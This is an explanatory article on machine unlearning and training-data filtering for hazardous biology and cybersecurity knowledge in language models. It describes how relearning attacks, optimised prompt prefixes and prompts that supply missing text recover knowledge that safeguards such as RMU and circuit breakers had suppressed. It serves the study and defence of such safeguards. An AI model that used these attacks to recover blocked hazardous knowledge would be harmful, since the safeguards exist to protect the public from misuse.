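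Filters also make it easy to give different people different access. With unlearning, a company would have to keep a second model for approved users, but with filters Anthropic needs only one set of weights. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, for security specialists and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted. In September 2026, only certain US organisations had access to it.

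## Models that never saw the hazardous text

Any lasting protection on a downloaded model has to be in its weights, and the unlearning methods in the earlier tests mostly left the hazardous knowledge there. The most direct way to keep that knowledge out is never to train the model on hazardous text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Deep Ignorance*, and their results give an idea of what successful unlearning would have to match.

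### Filtering the training data

The researchers wanted models that know little of the biology in the WMDP exam but are otherwise normal. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92 percent of documents pass at this point.
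2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one concerns the hazardous subjects. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents.

The whole procedure added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they dropped every document that the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of the main training documents and 9.4 percent of those in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0 percent of that phase's documents. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model had the same amount of training.

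For comparison, the team applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model because they had been the hardest safeguard to remove by fine-tuning in earlier tests. In one version, the team added latent adversarial training, which trains the model while an attack alters its hidden states.

A model can do well on the WMDP questions without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore first narrowed the set to 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also prepared 1,076 questions in a format that hides the options from the model and measures the probability it assigns to the text of each answer.

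In this second format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, as intended, but circuit breakers lowered that score slightly more than filtering did. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The main attack fine-tuned each model on WMDP's biology forget set, the same documents that had supplied the blocklist, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over the other safeguards. Previous methods had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

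A second attack trained the models on Wikipedia articles instead of the hazardous documents. The models with circuit breakers rapidly regained the ability to answer questions about hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles can't have taught the answers, because the filtered models were trained on them too, so the circuit breakers must have left the knowledge in place.

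It is less clear how much protection this gives in practice. The long attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can usually run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, because an attacker would need many documents on the right subjects and enough expertise to choose them. That seems plausible for unpublished laboratory experience, but much less so for facts in published papers.

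The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the original biology questions, and they didn't train any of them to hold a conversation. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn, a problem Barez and colleagues warned about with unlearning.

The team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect facts and added the results to the last phase of training. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even training on incorrect biology helped the models guess the answers.

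### Relearning as a test of removal

Relearning attacks can test whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed, because a model with suppressed knowledge may recover it after a little fine-tuning, even on another subject. A model that was never trained on the subject has to learn it from the new data. The models that Łucki and colleagues tested regained much of their hazardous biology knowledge after fine-tuning on ten harmless samples.

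The number of steps until the knowledge returns means little by itself. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that it needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, which is usually too expensive to train. They designed a test that does without one, starting from a strict definition of removal:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. After complete removal, the weights would look the same whichever year was correct, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody could guess the year from them more reliably than by tossing a coin. If an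 attacker could read the right year from the weights nine times out of ten, about 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of information would remain.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts.
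4. They test it on the last fifth, which the fine-tuning left out.

If the model now answers these last questions correctly, the knowledge must have been in its weights. The test used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: dates from the 20th century, general exam questions, WMDP questions that don't overlap in content, and birth years of invented people. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set.

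Every unlearning method failed to withstand the attack. When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent, fine-tuning restored its accuracy on the unlearned material to at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

The 88 percent figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65 percent on questions with four options, 88 percent of that is about 57 percent. A model that knew nothing would score 25 percent by guessing, which would count as a recovery of 38 percent. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a recovery of (57.2 − 25) / (65 − 25), or about 80 percent, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

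Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that the model could only guess on the questions it was supposed to keep answering, fine-tuning still recovered many of the unlearned dates.

### Recovery from loosely related text

An attacker may not have four fifths of the forbidden facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (ICLR 2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues tried public text that is only related to the subject. For hazardous knowledge, they chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same topics and had GPT write general paragraphs from them, making sure that none directly answered a test question. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model rated each reply from 1 to 10.

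In a second experiment, they trained a model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then made it unlearn the excerpt. The relearning text consisted of general facts about the main characters and included no text from the excerpt. To test the model, they gave it the first half of an 80-word passage and used ROUGE-L to measure how much its continuation overlapped with the original.

| Model | WMDP answers, out of 10 | Harry Potter overlap |
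|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.92 | 0.84 |
| After gradient ascent | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| The same model after relearning | 6.20 | 0.78 |
| After NPO | 1.29 | 0.03 |
| The same model after relearning | 4.97 | 0.72 |

The Harry Potter result is the stronger evidence. A model can't get the exact wording of a passage from a general description of Hermione, so it must have kept the wording. The WMDP ratings measure how relevant a reply is to the question, so a fluent wrong answer could score well.

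A toy experiment with first names suggests why related text works. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise long lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then made it unlearn the lists. They then fine-tuned it on the parts of the lists that ended with "Anthony" and never showed it "Mark". The model again wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in a list, in 23 percent of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. The unlearning had made both names improbable but had left the association between them intact, so retraining the model on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

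Related text worked much better than unrelated text. Lists of women's names brought the pair back 20 percent of the time, and gibberish did so 9 percent of the time. A relearning attack may therefore fail because it used the wrong text.

When Hu and colleagues attacked RMU, they easily recovered multiple-choice answers but couldn't get the model to complete sentences on the unlearned subject. They note that a prompt filter could still block the questions, since their attack changes only the model.

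### Tests that may teach the answers

A relearning attack can mislead in the opposite direction if the test supplies the knowledge it is meant to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy improved significantly, although it had never seen any text about the authors in the test. TOFU evidently contains patterns that help a model guess, so a rise in accuracy after relearning doesn't by itself prove that the model had the knowledge before.

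They raise a similar objection to the optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues used on the hazardous biology questions. The prefix had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Storing the answers to 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Lucky guesses reduce this, so the prefix had enough room to hold the answers.

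The prefix had room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contained them. Although the search compared the protected model with the original, which knew the subject, it used only six questions, which could hardly convey a thousand unrelated facts.

To support their objection, Feng and colleagues overtrained a small Llama model on the exam's answers, used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that model, and gave the prefix to an ordinary copy of the model. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. This shows that a prefix can raise the score of a model that has not unlearned anything, but the prefix may have made the model better at multiple-choice tests in general without supplying any knowledge of biology.

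The answer format also had a large effect. With an optimised prefix, the unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3 percent when it had to write out its answer. An attacker who wants an explanation would have gained very little from this prefix.

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack could add, and that they check several answer formats. The relearning experiments suggest further precautions. Deeb and Roger's invented birth years are independent of each other, so fine-tuning on some can't reveal the rest. For the Wikipedia attack in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used text without the answers and ran the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned them. The comparison with that model is the most convincing precaution, because it also catches patterns in the questions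 that nobody noticed. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers can use them as controls without paying for the training.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering training data cannot help a model that has already been trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar results after training. They first asked whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge if it behaves exactly as though it had never learned it.

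Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the first until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost perfectly, even on Korean text. Judged by behaviour alone, this would be ideal unlearning. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the model originally trained on both languages learned it much faster.

A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model. It took about as long to learn Korean as the model it imitated did. The two imitators gave nearly identical outputs but had different starting weights. The experiment worked the same way with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

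This imitation is a form of distillation, which companies already use to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first and distilling afterwards. If the unlearned model gives useless predictions for Korean text, the new model can't learn Korean from them, and it never receives the old weights, which may still contain the knowledge.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so the team developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

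θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair longer.

At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. Because that is still a lot of computation, the method makes most sense for companies that already plan to distil a model and would only have to add the unlearning step.

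Those results come from very small models and artificial tasks. For WMDP, the researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning there too, but the general MMLU score fell by 4.88 points on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team used text equal to only 0.015 percent of the model's original training data for the repair, and expects better results with more.

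### Unlearning that is harder to reverse

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning itself more durable, without rebuilding the model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the usual failure by looking at the directions in which a model's internal states vary. A few directions account for most of the variation across texts. Unlearning mainly changes the states along these dominant directions, and relearning easily reverses those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attack reverses along direction k is roughly

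1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If c × σₖ² is 0.03 for a dominant direction, 100 steps reverse 95 percent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of that variance, they reverse only 3 percent.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the states before calculating the unlearning loss, so training acts mainly on the rest. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percent, on the kind of test Deeb and Roger used. MLP Breaking turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, much as circuit breakers do with hidden states. CIR removes widely shared directions from each weight update.

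| Method | Biology: unlearned | Relearned | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Relearned | Dates: unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The original model scored 64.0 percent on biology, 57.6 percent on cybersecurity and 68.4 percent on dates. The full combination stayed close to chance on biology even after the attack, and it lowered MMLU by less than one point. But most of the improvement on biology came from the older methods. Adding MCU to RMU alone barely helped, and the model scored 48.7 percent after relearning.

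These results are much better than those Deeb and Roger found in 2024, but they may reflect slow relearning rather than removal. By the formula above, 10,000 steps would reverse 95 percent of the change even along the minor direction. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the attacker's updates along such directions tend to cancel out, so the knowledge would stay lost. An attack as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance* would test that argument well.

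Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, also find that it matters which parts of a model change. Earlier work had suggested that unlearning lasts longer if it moves the weights further from their original values. But random damage moves them a long way too. Chen and colleagues instead score each weight by its size and by how active its input is on the two sets of text:

importance for forgetting = |weight| × activity on the forget set / activity on the retain set

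A weight of 0.5 whose input has an activity of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set scores 2. If the activities are swapped, it scores 0.125. The method sets high-scoring weights to zero and can spare those that matter for the retain set. Fine-tuning on harmless text should then do little to restore the zeroed weights, because that text hardly activates their inputs.

A test on the TOFU benchmark included a control model that had never learned about the authors the other models were meant to forget. After relearning attacks on one-billion-parameter Llama models, a score for how easily answers about those authors could be extracted averaged 0.07 for the control, 0.09 for the pruned model and 0.53 for RMU. The pruned model was close to the control on this measure, but its score for general usefulness was only 0.44, compared with 0.59 for the control.

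Pruning also caused a large loss in general performance in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose MMLU score fell from 79 to 67 percent. Its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 58 to 43 percent, which is still far above guessing, and relearning on harmless data didn't raise it again.

### When the prompt supplies the missing text

Even perfect removal doesn't prevent ununlearning, in which the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes "tiger" completely, a user can still describe an animal as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "striped" or "big",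 but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

The researchers conclude that a developer who wants to forbid a subject needs filters even after exact unlearning. Their paper includes no experiment, but *Deep Ignorance* provides one. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology papers and had Claude write a question about each. The questions were hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for anyone who had it. The filtered models lacked the facts themselves but did well when the prompt included the abstract.

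A filtered model with circuit breakers often failed to answer even when given the abstract, because circuit breakers disrupt the model's processing of the whole subject. The combination also resisted two attacks that had worked fairly well against filtering alone in multiple-choice tests. One put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, and the other altered the model's hidden states. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

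An attacker who can already find the right paper gains less from a model that summarises it, and O'Brien and colleagues expect little extra danger when a search engine would be enough. The danger seems greater if the model can search for papers itself and explain them to someone who couldn't understand them alone.

The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. A company could leave hazardous biology out of the weights, keep the papers in a separate database, and give the model access to them only when it is serving vetted researchers.

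### Mickey Mouse without Disney's pictures

Image models can also produce things that their developers left out of the training data. CommonCanvas is a family of image generators trained on roughly 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the project, people rated the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2.

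*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* treats CommonCanvas as an example of ideal removal because its training data included none of Disney's copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model still draws a recognisable Mickey when prompted. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) also shows pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by the CommonCanvas-XL-C version. These pictures were selected, so they show that the model can draw the characters but not how often it does.

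CommonCanvas's training data still included personal photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears. Most of the pictures had no suitable captions, so the developers used another model to write them, and that model may have supplied the character's name. CommonCanvas therefore shows what happens when developers remove one source of a concept and leave others, not that a model can draw a character absent from its training data.

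The filtered language models did better because detailed virology appears in relatively few documents, which can be identified with a list of technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge of this kind but not for general tendencies. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained with it. A famous cartoon character is also hard to filter out, because he appears on T-shirts, balloons and birthday cakes in photographs that have nothing to do with Disney.
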